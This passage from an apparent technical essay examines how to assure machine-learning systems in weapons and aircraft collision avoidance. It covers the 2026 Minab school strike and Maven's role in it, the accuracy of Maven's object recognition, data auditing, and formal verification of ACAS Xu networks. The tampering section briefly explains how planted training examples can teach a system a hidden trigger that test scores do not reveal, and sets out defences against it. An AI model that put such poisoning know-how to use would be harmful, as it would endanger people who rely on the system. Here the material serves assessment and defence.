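| Type of encounter | TCAS advisories | ACAS X advisories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
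| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |
| These types together | 51,682 | 29,405 | −43% |

The paper reports a 38 percent increase on parallel approaches, slightly more than its counts imply. Either way, a reader who saw only the bottom row would conclude that pilots at every airport could expect fewer interruptions.

Parallel approaches may carry little risk, but they accounted for 12 percent of all TCAS advisories in the US monitoring data. A table comparing the situations in the model with those in the monitoring data would have shown, before anyone ran the optimiser, that the model left out parallel approaches.

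The omission seems to have come from asking only where collisions happen. A system that issues advisories also needs examples where the right response is to do nothing, especially ones that look dangerous on radar.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher count of 168 children and 14 teachers, as cited in Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026).

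The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. US records still classified the site as a military facility. The evidence against that classification had been building up for years:

- **2013 to 2016:** A wall appeared between the school and the compound, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Military Times cites.
- **2017:** Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances, apparently complete.
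- **2018:** An image showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.
- **2019:** A US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the remark never reached commanders.
- **After 2019:** Analysts reviewed the same building several more times, and nobody updated the database.

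The Los Angeles Times reported the analyst's remark in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The school was not hard to find by other means. It had a website and was active on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

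CNN's sources, quoted by Aydogan, said that the target-development platform displayed alerts when information needed rechecking, but that commanders in a hurry set them aside. Much of the information behind the opening strikes was more than 10 years old. Analysts had updated information on mobile and higher-threat sites first, leaving fixed sites such as this one until last.

### What the Maven Smart System did

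Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 inputs, including satellite images and intelligence records, to help staff rank targets and plan strikes. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, entered the Minab site into the system with its old classification. The system then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that staff had needed hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts, and that Maven cut much of that work to minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials also said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. They could not explain where that expectation came from.

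Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, some staff relied on the software for a check it did not perform.

### Human records or reliance on AI

Early reporting blamed people for the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and unnamed sources, who said the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that people had compiled over decades. They said the military uses AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets. By this account, analysts missed changes in satellite images and publicly available information, and software that compared images or searched the internet might have prevented the strike.

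The officials who spoke in September said AI played a larger role. They described an accumulation of small failures, including overreliance on AI, old intelligence, a compressed schedule and cuts to the staff who assess civilian harm. Centcom's civilian harm team had shrunk from 10 people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

These readings mostly concern different questions. There is little dispute that the wrong entry came from people and unconnected databases. It is less clear why nobody corrected it before the launch. The claim that staff relied on Maven is plausible, but it comes from anonymous officials who did not say how many people did so or what those people would otherwise have checked. The New Indian Express points out that no available reporting establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Albergotti's argument that AI could have caught the error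 is also reasonable, but only for a system set up to look for such errors.

It matters who stands behind each claim, because much of what the public knows comes from leaks:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The US failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and there are reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime | UN fact-finding mission, published findings |
| The incident remains under investigation | Pentagon spokesperson |
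| An analyst's 2019 remark never reached the target database | Anonymous people familiar with the Pentagon investigation |
| Commanders set aside alerts about old data | Anonymous sources, through CNN |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Anonymous officials involved in the investigation |
| Maven was not at fault | Palantir, which has an interest in the answer |

By late September 2026 the Pentagon had not released its report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN finding, and that weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have.

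### How accurately Maven identifies objects

Maven is also the name of the Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that trained software to recognise objects in drone and satellite images. According to Pentagon figures from a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Military Times, the software was correct about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

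At those rates, the software would misidentify about 400 objects in 1,000 and the analysts 160. The software's overall accuracy depends on how many of the test images showed bad weather. If a fifth of them did and the software got 30 percent of those right, it got 67.5 percent right in good weather. If half of them did, the figure for good weather would be 90 percent. An assessor would need separate figures for good and bad weather. They would also need to know what kinds of mistake were made, since overlooking a truck and labelling a bus as a rocket launcher count equally in an accuracy score.

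The figures are weak evidence about Minab, because the target there came from a stored list and no known step depended on recognising an object in an image. They are also at least two years old, so they are a poor guide to the current software.

A correct identification can still lead to a wrong strike. In 2019, during the US raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the survivor, who lost an arm, said he and his two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The vehicle detection was correct, but nothing in the published account suggests that the software could identify who was inside.

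In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for the effect of Maven's software on civilians in Somalia, where US forces introduced it in December 2017. The study uses records kept by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts:

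| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

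The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is weak. The shares in the last row correspond to roughly nine strikes before and 31 after. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about a quarter of the time.

The study cannot separate the software's effect from that of policy either. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but the administration loosened that rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The number of strikes that used AI is classified. Shabibi acknowledges these limits and concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

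That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't rule out that Maven contributed to civilian harm. One of the programme's aims was to find more targets faster, and more strikes can kill more civilians even if each is as careful as before. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software, but this information is rarely disclosed. Airwars describes a set of strikes in Iraq after which Centcom's chief technology officer publicly said that Maven had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty.

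### Tracing and relabelling the examples

Existing guidance on auditing data does not cover the most dangerous uses. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), written for the European space industry, gives guidelines on selecting, preparing and validating data, but it excludes software in the highest criticality category. An assessor of a weapon or a collision avoidance system therefore has to go beyond these guidelines.

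A sensible first step is to check for a provenance record, which shows where each example came from. It should list the sensor or file, the date, the person or program that assigned the label, the evidence used and every later change. If the records show that 40 percent of the "hostile" labels came from an older system's output, the assessor can investigate those labels next.

The assessor then has other experts relabel a random sample. If 2 percent of the labels are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error. A sample of 400 would contain about eight, from which the assessor could estimate that the true error rate is between roughly 0.9 and 3.9 percent. In the invented test set, those 400 cases would include about 10 of the friendly jets without an IFF reply, eight of them with the wrong label. Sorting the errors by type of aircraft would show that they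 are concentrated in this group.

Random samples are much less useful for finding rare errors. For the same 95 percent chance of finding an error that affects one label in 10,000, the experts would have to relabel 30,000 cases. It makes more sense to relabel every example in the groups where a mistake could kill someone, such as all 250 jets.

The new labellers must not see the old labels, and they should work from different evidence. Repeated review did not help at Minab. A reviewer who opens a file headed "naval facility" and sees a walled site beside a naval base has little reason to object. If two labellers each err independently on 5 percent of cases, both will be wrong on about one case in 400. If the second accepts every label from the first, their full agreement will make the labels look reliable, but both will be wrong on one case in 20.

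A coverage table shows which operating conditions the training examples are missing. The assessor divides the conditions into cells and counts the examples in each. With six types of aircraft, four IFF states, five altitude bands and three kinds of weather, there are 360 cells, so 10,000 examples would average about 28 per cell. Real data are never spread that evenly, and many cells will be empty. For each empty cell, developers have to collect examples, show that the combination cannot occur, or exclude it from the operating conditions.

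### Expiry dates for stored facts

Each entry in the reference data needs a date after which nobody may rely on it without checking it again. The faster sites change, the sooner that date should come. Suppose that one military site in 1,000 turns to civilian use each year. On a list of 1,000 targets that analysts last checked 10 years ago, about ten would now be civilian. If they had checked every entry within the past year, at most about one would be. A military could estimate the real rate by checking a random sample of old entries against new images.

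An expiry date should also restrict how an entry can be used. CNN's sources said the Pentagon's platform already flagged old information, and commanders overrode the alerts. If much of the data was more than 10 years old, the alerts must have appeared on a large share of the targets, so they didn't help in choosing which to check first. A stricter design would change an expired entry to "unknown" and keep the site off any strike list until a named person confirmed it from recent evidence.

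An audit should also examine the order in which entries are checked. Updating the entries for mobile launchers first makes sense for an officer worried about being attacked. To prevent civilian deaths, however, old entries for fixed buildings in towns should come near the top, because people move into such buildings and build schools beside them.

Tools that hold remarks about a site should also send them to the database that holds its classification. The analyst's remark was reason enough to suspend the old classification until someone reviewed it, even if it did not prove that the building was a school.

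### Duplicates and leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases gets into the training data, so that a system can score well by memorizing those cases. Radar data are prone to leakage because two radars may record the same flight, and one flight yields hundreds of nearly identical observations a second apart. If developers divide the observations at random, most flights will end up in both the training and test sets.

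Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 test cases have a near-copy in the training data. The system gets all of those right and 90 percent of the other 7,000. It scores 93 percent, but its accuracy on new flights is 90 percent, so the test understates its error rate by 30 percent. Developers can avoid this by assigning whole flights, or better, whole days or regions, to either training or testing. The assessor can then search for near-copies between the two sets.

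Removing duplicates matters within the training data as well. A single mislabelled flight with 600 observations counts as 600 wrong examples.

### What automated label checks catch and miss

Developers can't check millions of labels by hand, so they use software to find the suspicious ones. A common method trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. If the model assigns a very low probability to a recorded label, the software flags that example for a person to review.

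Having reviewers check only the labels that a program flags as suspect works well for scattered errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels, scattered at random, are wrong, and the program flags 80 percent of the wrong labels and 2 percent of the right ones. Reviewers then examine 356 examples instead of 10,000 and correct 160 errors. Forty remain, so the share of wrong labels falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent.

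The method can do harm when the labelling errors are consistent. If 200 of the 250 friendly jets in the earlier example are labelled "hostile", a model trained on that data learns that a jet like this is hostile about 80 percent of the time. It therefore flags the 50 correct labels as errors and leaves the 200 wrong ones alone. If the developers let the program correct labels automatically, it would relabel those 50 jets as "hostile" and remove the last examples from which the system could have learned that such jets are friendly.

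To find an error that is consistent throughout the data, auditors need evidence from outside it. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This might well have caught the error at Minab, where the internal records agreed with one another but the school's website and the business listings contradicted them.

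Palantir has since added something similar to Maven. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that new functions re-examine the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, and that they have already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but hard to evaluate, because the account gives no count of anomalies or false flags and, most importantly, nobody has said how many known errors the functions would miss. A tester could measure that by planting wrong entries in a copy of the database, including some that several records support, and counting how many the functions find.

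Public sources are also incomplete. A check against them would miss a school that has no website and is not shown on a map, so finding no mismatch should not extend an entry's expiry date.

### Deliberate tampering

Someone who alters data on purpose will try to hide the change from auditors. A person who can add training examples might teach a system to treat some unusual pattern as friendly. Ordinary test cases do not contain the pattern, so the system's test score would stay the same. Relabelling a random sample of the training examples offers little protection, because if 10 of 10,000 examples are false, a sample of 400 will miss all of them about two times in three.

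Defence therefore depends mostly on controlling who can change the data. Each change should need a second person's approval and leave a permanent record. Developers can also compute a digital fingerprint of each approved data set, a short code that changes if the data change. They can then recompute it before every training run to check that it still matches. This reveals later changes, but not problems that were already in the data when the fingerprint was first computed. Data from outside suppliers need the same provenance records as the developer's own.

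Deleting an entry from reference data is as dangerous as adding a false one. If someone removes a hospital from a list of protected sites, no false record remains for anyone to find. The assessor should therefore compare each new version with an archived copy and ask why any entry is missing.

An opponent can also distort the data by flying differently in peacetime than in war, since air forces know that others record their flights. Access controls cannot prevent this. Testers should include behaviour that the opponent's aircraft are capable of but have never shown, and a separate team should collect those test cases from sources the developers did not use.

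## Proving properties of the learned system mathematically

A neural network trained on correct examples can still be wrong, because training reduces its errors on those examples but doesn't limit what it does between them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the usual process for certifying avionics software fails for a neural network because the process relies on a complete specification. A network's specification is usually just a set of examples, and training doesn't guarantee that the network matches even those.

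Formal verification can fill part of this gap by proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range, even if the range contains infinitely many inputs. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tried.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of units that multiply their inputs by fixed weights, add up the results and pass the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Suppose a tiny invented network receives the distance x to an intruder, in nautical miles, and calculates

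h = max(0, x − 2)

y = 3 − x + 2h

The system advises a turn whenever y is positive. The property to prove is that it advises a turn at every distance from 0 to 4 miles.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between 0 and 4, then x − 2 lies between −2 and 2, so h lies between 0 and 2. The term 3 − x lies between −1 and 3, and 2h lies between 0 and 4. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends puts y between −1 and 7. This range includes negative numbers, so the method has not proved the property. It has not disproved it either, because −1 combines x = 4 with h = 0, but h is 2 when x is 4.

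The proof splits the problem at the ReLU. Up to 2 miles, h is zero and y = 3 − x, which lies between 1 and 3. Beyond 2 miles, h = x − 2, so y = 3 − x + 2(x − 2) = x − 1, which also lies between 1 and 3. Since y is never below 1, the system always advises a turn. If the designer had used 1.5 instead of 3 in the formula, the same split would have given y = −0.5 at 2 miles, making that input a counterexample (an input for which the property fails).

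Another option is to cut the range of distances into smaller pieces and apply interval bounds to each. With cuts at 2, 2.5 and 3 miles, the lower bound on y is positive in all four pieces, which proves the property without splitting the ReLU.

### Splitting cases in larger networks

Each ReLU is an either-or choice, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. The difficulty comes entirely from these choices. The rest of the network consists of linear formulas, which standard algorithms handle easily, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains.

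Solvers therefore try to split as few ReLUs as possible. Interval bounds make some splits unnecessary. If the input to a ReLU lies between 1 and 5 for the whole range under study, the ReLU never outputs zero and needs no split. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that postpones splitting the rest. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations as it searches for a counterexample. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when the repairs fail. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a paper on verifying convolutional networks, which are often used for images, many ReLUs never need a split. But the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

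### The experimental ACAS Xu networks

Much of the research on proofs about neural networks uses the same example, an experimental version of ACAS Xu that advises uncrewed aircraft to turn left or right. The full table of scores for these turns takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers cut its size by a factor of 180, but it still needed more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics.

Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the thinned table in a thousandth of the space. When they used an ordinary measure of error in training, the network matched only 72 to 74 percent of the table's turn advisories, because a tiny error in a cost can change which advisory has the lowest one. They then put a heavier penalty on errors that raised the best advisory's cost or lowered another's, which increased the match to 90 to 94 percent. The network still disagrees with up to a tenth of the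 table's turn advisories, so a proof about the table would not apply to the network.

A later design uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 units, and together they take up about 3 megabytes. Each receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, then scores five options: no alert, a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) to either side, or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to either side. The networks copy an early prototype, so their faults are not necessarily faults of the standardised ACAS Xu.

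*Reluplex* showed on these networks that its solver could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools could. The properties it checked concerned single decisions, for example, that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes a way to find such properties automatically. A program groups nearby inputs that share the same correct advisory, and the solver then checks whether any other input in the same region gets a different one. From about 2.7 million inputs, this method produced 177 proved regions. In 125 of them the network always gives the correct advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong advisory. The search also found inputs for which the network advises a strong right turn when no alert is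 needed, and the developers confirmed such errors.

### Why correct single decisions can still lead to a collision

Suppose the property to be proved is that a network advises a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network that alternates every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn satisfies this property in every decision, but the aircraft swings 3 degrees one way and 3 degrees back, and flies almost straight into the intruder.

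A proof can rule out a collision only if it is closed-loop, meaning it covers the network and the aircraft's motion together over time. Each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which changes the network's next input, and this cycle repeats for a minute or more.

### Searching backward from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted a closed-loop proof for all 45 networks. They worked backward from collisions, which avoided following the many encounters that end harmlessly.

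In the toy grid from the first section, for example, two aircraft collide only if they are level with each other at closest approach. With one step left, only a level pair can collide, because aircraft one block apart follow an advisory that keeps them apart. With two steps left, again only a level pair is in danger. With three steps left, the table tells aircraft one block apart to wait, so they can drift level and may later collide, but aircraft two blocks apart cannot collide. The search therefore proves that a separation of two blocks is enough, without examining aircraft farther apart.

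For ACAS Xu, the search goes like this:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. Here a collision means that the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have lost vertical separation.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations, and discard any in which they would have given a different advisory.
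4. Repeat from the situations that remain.

The search from a cell ends when no earlier situations remain, which proves that the cell is unreachable. It also ends if it reaches a situation where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, which is outside the system's range. In that case, reversing the steps gives an encounter that ends in a collision even though the system was working throughout.

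Step 3 requires a finite number of possible network inputs, so Bak and Tran analysed a modified system that rounds the inputs before passing them to a network. At first they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, so a network receives the same input for every position within a 500-foot square. The aircraft's motion remains exact. This rounding produced 1,267,200 collision cells to start from. The analysis only had to run the networks, whatever their size or internal structure.

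The search may find collisions caused by the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks. If the aircraft then missed each other, Bak and Tran halved the size of the rounding steps and searched again.

The assumptions favour the system. Sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and turns at exactly the advised rate, both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A system that fails in these conditions is unlikely to be safe in harder ones.

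### Collisions found within a minute

The proof failed quickly. The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision, and the original networks had collisions too. Bak and Tran describe four of them:

| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear |
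| 114 | 1,100 | The system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept advising a right turn during the last few seconds, when stopping would probably have avoided the collision |
| 111 | 390 | The system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision |

In the second encounter, the intruder approaches from behind. The aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path, and based on their published starting positions and speeds, the two would pass about 4,300 feet apart if the aircraft kept flying straight. The network advises a right turn, and over the next 54 seconds the aircraft turns almost 90 degrees and the two end up 254 feet apart. A risk ratio doesn't show whether a system that greatly reduces collisions overall also causes some that would not otherwise have happened.

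Bak and Tran identified a likely cause for the fourth collision. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When an intruder directly behind moves slightly to one side, the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the situation has hardly changed. The switch from left to right happened at exactly that jump. Giving the networks x and y coordinates for the intruder's position instead would remove the jump.

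The first two encounters pair a very slow drone with an intruder flying at about the speed of sound. That combination is rare, but the designers trained the networks for a range of speeds that includes it. The fourth encounter is harder to dismiss because its speeds, 111 and 390 feet per second (66 and 231 knots), are ordinary.

### A proof for fast aircraft only

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft that could not get out of the way, so Bak and Tran repeated the analysis at higher speeds. They proved that the rounded system prevents all collisions when the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, whatever the intruder's speed. The proof rounded positions to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet per second, which was finer than before. It covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The third collision in the table occurred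 with the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below the proven range.

The proved range is not very useful in itself, because few uncrewed aircraft fly at 590 to 710 knots. The proof also applies only to the rounded system, not to the original networks, which might behave differently somewhere within a 250-foot square. A manufacturer could close that gap by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, so that the aircraft uses the system that the proof covers. Bak and Tran expect this to make the system perform slightly worse, but it would behave like a large table, which might make it easier to certify.

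Another gap is that the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 1,200 feet per second each cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. The search would probably catch a similar encounter that began a fraction of a second earlier, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

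A failed proof can still be useful to an assessor. The search identified specific encounters that engineers can replay and correct, including some at speeds where random simulation of the same networks produced no collisions.

### Searching forward from the start of an encounter

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) worked forward in time, using smaller networks of their own. They divided the possible situations into cells and used a solver to find every advisory a network could give in each cell. They then marked every cell the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until they found no new cells. If none of the marked cells contains a collision, the aircraft is safe for all time.

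The method is conservative because it assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. A successful proof therefore holds for the original networks, without rounding, but a failed proof may be a false alarm.

A system that advised climbs and descents was proved safe against an intruder in level flight. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration varied by 5 feet per second squared either way, but not by 6. A system that advised turns was proved to keep the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart, but only if both flew exactly as the model assumed, at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. The proof failed when turn rates varied slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks. The proof then held for a variation of 0.2 degrees per second, but the new version alerts more often.

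Forward search was also much slower, taking 227 processor-hours to analyse the turning networks. For the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's method took about two processor-hours (61 seconds on 128 virtual processors) to prove the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe.

### Checking the tables of ACAS X

The version of ACAS X for airliners uses a table, so proving its properties doesn't involve ReLUs, but the table is enormous. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) analysed a version that was still in development. They first worked out a safe region for each advisory, which is the set of situations in which following it is certain to prevent a near mid-air collision, provided the intruder flies straight.

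For example, suppose both aircraft are in level flight at the same height, and the system advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The pilot accelerates upward at a quarter of a g, or about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the advised rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and then gains 25 feet every second. It is 100 feet above the intruder after about 5.6 seconds. The climb is safe if the two aircraft will take longer than that to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the limit becomes 10.6 seconds.

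The team proved the general formulas with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. This let a computer compare the formulas with the table at 648,591,384,375 points without simulating any flights. With a three-second pilot delay, 97.7 percent of the points were either safe or could not be made safe by any advisory. At the other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion points, the table's advice did not meet the conditions for safety, although another advisory would have.

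*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a longer analysis, reports that the comparison took about eight days on ten 48-core computers. It found a similar number of counterexamples among only the 196 billion points at which no advisory is yet in force, which would make the share nearly 8 percent.

Most of these counterexamples are probably harmless. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary, to avoid disturbing pilots needlessly. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for one later correction, the count fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's delay and acceleration. The formulas are also conservative, so some advisories that fail them are safe.

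Some counterexamples did expose bad advice. In one, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second, an intruder 600 feet higher is descending at 25 feet per second, and they will pass each other in 20 seconds. If neither changes course, the first aircraft will climb 660 feet and the intruder will descend to 100 feet above the first aircraft's starting height, so they will pass 560 feet apart. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the first aircraft levels off at a quarter of a g, it will climb only about 68 feet more and pass about 32 feet from the intruder, unless a later advisory changes its path. The developers had found the same behaviour in simulation and were already correcting it.

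Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. In flight, ACAS X interpolates costs between the table's points, and the resulting advice can differ from the advice at every neighbouring point. Suppose the costs of climbing, descending and giving no alert are 0, 0.10 and 0.04 at one point, and 0.10, 0 and 0.04 at the next. The lowest-cost action is to climb at the first point and to descend at the second. Halfway between them, climbing and descending both have a cost of 0.05, so the system gives no alert, which still has a cost of 0.04. The comparison also left out the hand-written rules that ACAS X applies in flight, such as those for coordination between two equipped aircraft.

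### Proofs with no time limit

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, combined safe regions with solvers for neural networks. They started from rules that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe. These rules permit certain advisories in each situation, and a permitted advisory never takes the aircraft out of the region where the proof applies. A network that gives only permitted advisories therefore keeps the aircraft safe throughout the encounter. This means a proof about the network's single decisions is enough, as long as the property it proves comes from a proof about the aircraft's motion.

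The analysis covered eight networks that advise climbs and descents, one for each possible previous advisory, with 270 ReLUs each. For intruders in level flight, the two networks that take over after "do not climb" or "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and the program listed every unsafe region, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. In one example, the system tells the pilot to climb, then reverses to a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

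"Safe" has a narrow meaning here because the analysis ignored the decision to give no alert, so it doesn't cover a network that goes too long without giving an alert. A less complete search with climbing and descending intruders also found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks.

These results look worse than those of Julian and Kochenderfer, who proved a similar system safe, but the two studies used different networks and different starting points. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from the beginning, with the system active throughout. Teuber and colleagues included every situation from which a collision is still avoidable, and the system might never get into some of these. An assessor should ask whether each counterexample can arise in service before deciding how serious it is.

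The same method revealed faults in an airship controller that performed very well on average. The controller was unsafe in large parts of its operating range because unlikely gusts of wind could make it fail.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof holds only under its assumptions, which often leave out sensor error. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed errors of up to 5 percent in the intruder's position, the solver took about 100 times as long and the proof failed. In many cells of the state space, the turning system could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis could not rule out the system alternating between them until the aircraft collided.

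A pilot delay of three seconds had a similar effect on the system for climbs and descents. If the intruder is just above, the system advises a descent. A pilot still following an earlier instruction to climb passes above the intruder, and the system then reverses its advice, again too late for the pilot to follow. A hand-written rule against a second reversal restored the proof.

Most of these proofs also assume that the intruder flies straight or nearly so. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder manoeuvres independently and may make things worse. They proved that the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision if the encounter starts in a safe region and the intruder's acceleration stays below a set limit. They did not prove that ACAS X would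 advise that manoeuvre. No proof is possible against an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable than the pilot's own aircraft. A limit on acceleration is reasonable for civil traffic, but an attacking missile may well exceed it.

A network can also behave differently on the aircraft's processor than it does in the proof. Many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but processors round them. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't distinguish 100,000,001 from 100,000,000. Bak and Tran note that such errors can invalidate the results of verification tools. Their method avoids this problem by running the actual networks, as long as the aircraft's processor gives the same results as the computer that did the proof.

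Finally, the property may be incomplete. A proof that no collision can happen does not limit how many unnecessary alerts the system gives. When developers change a system to make a proof succeed, as they did with the retrained networks, an assessor should check how often the changed system alerts.

### Why "hostile" is hard to specify

Collision avoidance suits formal verification because the absence of collisions is, as Jeannin and colleagues put it, a "very clear specification". The positions of two aircraft are enough to determine whether they are too close. Whether an aircraft is hostile, however, depends on who controls it and what they intend, and no formula can derive that from speed, height and radar replies alone. A friendly jet with a dead transponder and an attacking aircraft can give a battery exactly the same inputs. Any classifier that must label both will get one wrong, so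 no proof can show that it is always right.

This difficulty extends beyond weapons. Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that researchers had not agreed on a formal definition of correctness for learned components.

Engineers can still prove narrower properties of a classifier:

- It never labels an aircraft with a valid IFF reply "hostile".
- A change of 5 knots in the measured speed never changes the label.
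- It never labels an aircraft on the published return route "hostile".

The property about IFF replies would not have protected the Tornado in 2003, because the aircraft did not reply. The property about the return route might have protected it, but would also protect an attacker who followed the same route.

The property about speed shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. The 177 regions in the ACAS Xu network rest on the assumption that inputs close to correctly labelled examples should get the same label. In the invented test set, labellers had marked 200 of the 250 friendly jets "hostile". If an engineer applied the same method to a cluster of those mislabelled jets, the solver could prove that the network labels every similar jet "hostile", and the engineer would record the region as safe.

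## Testing in simulation and in flight

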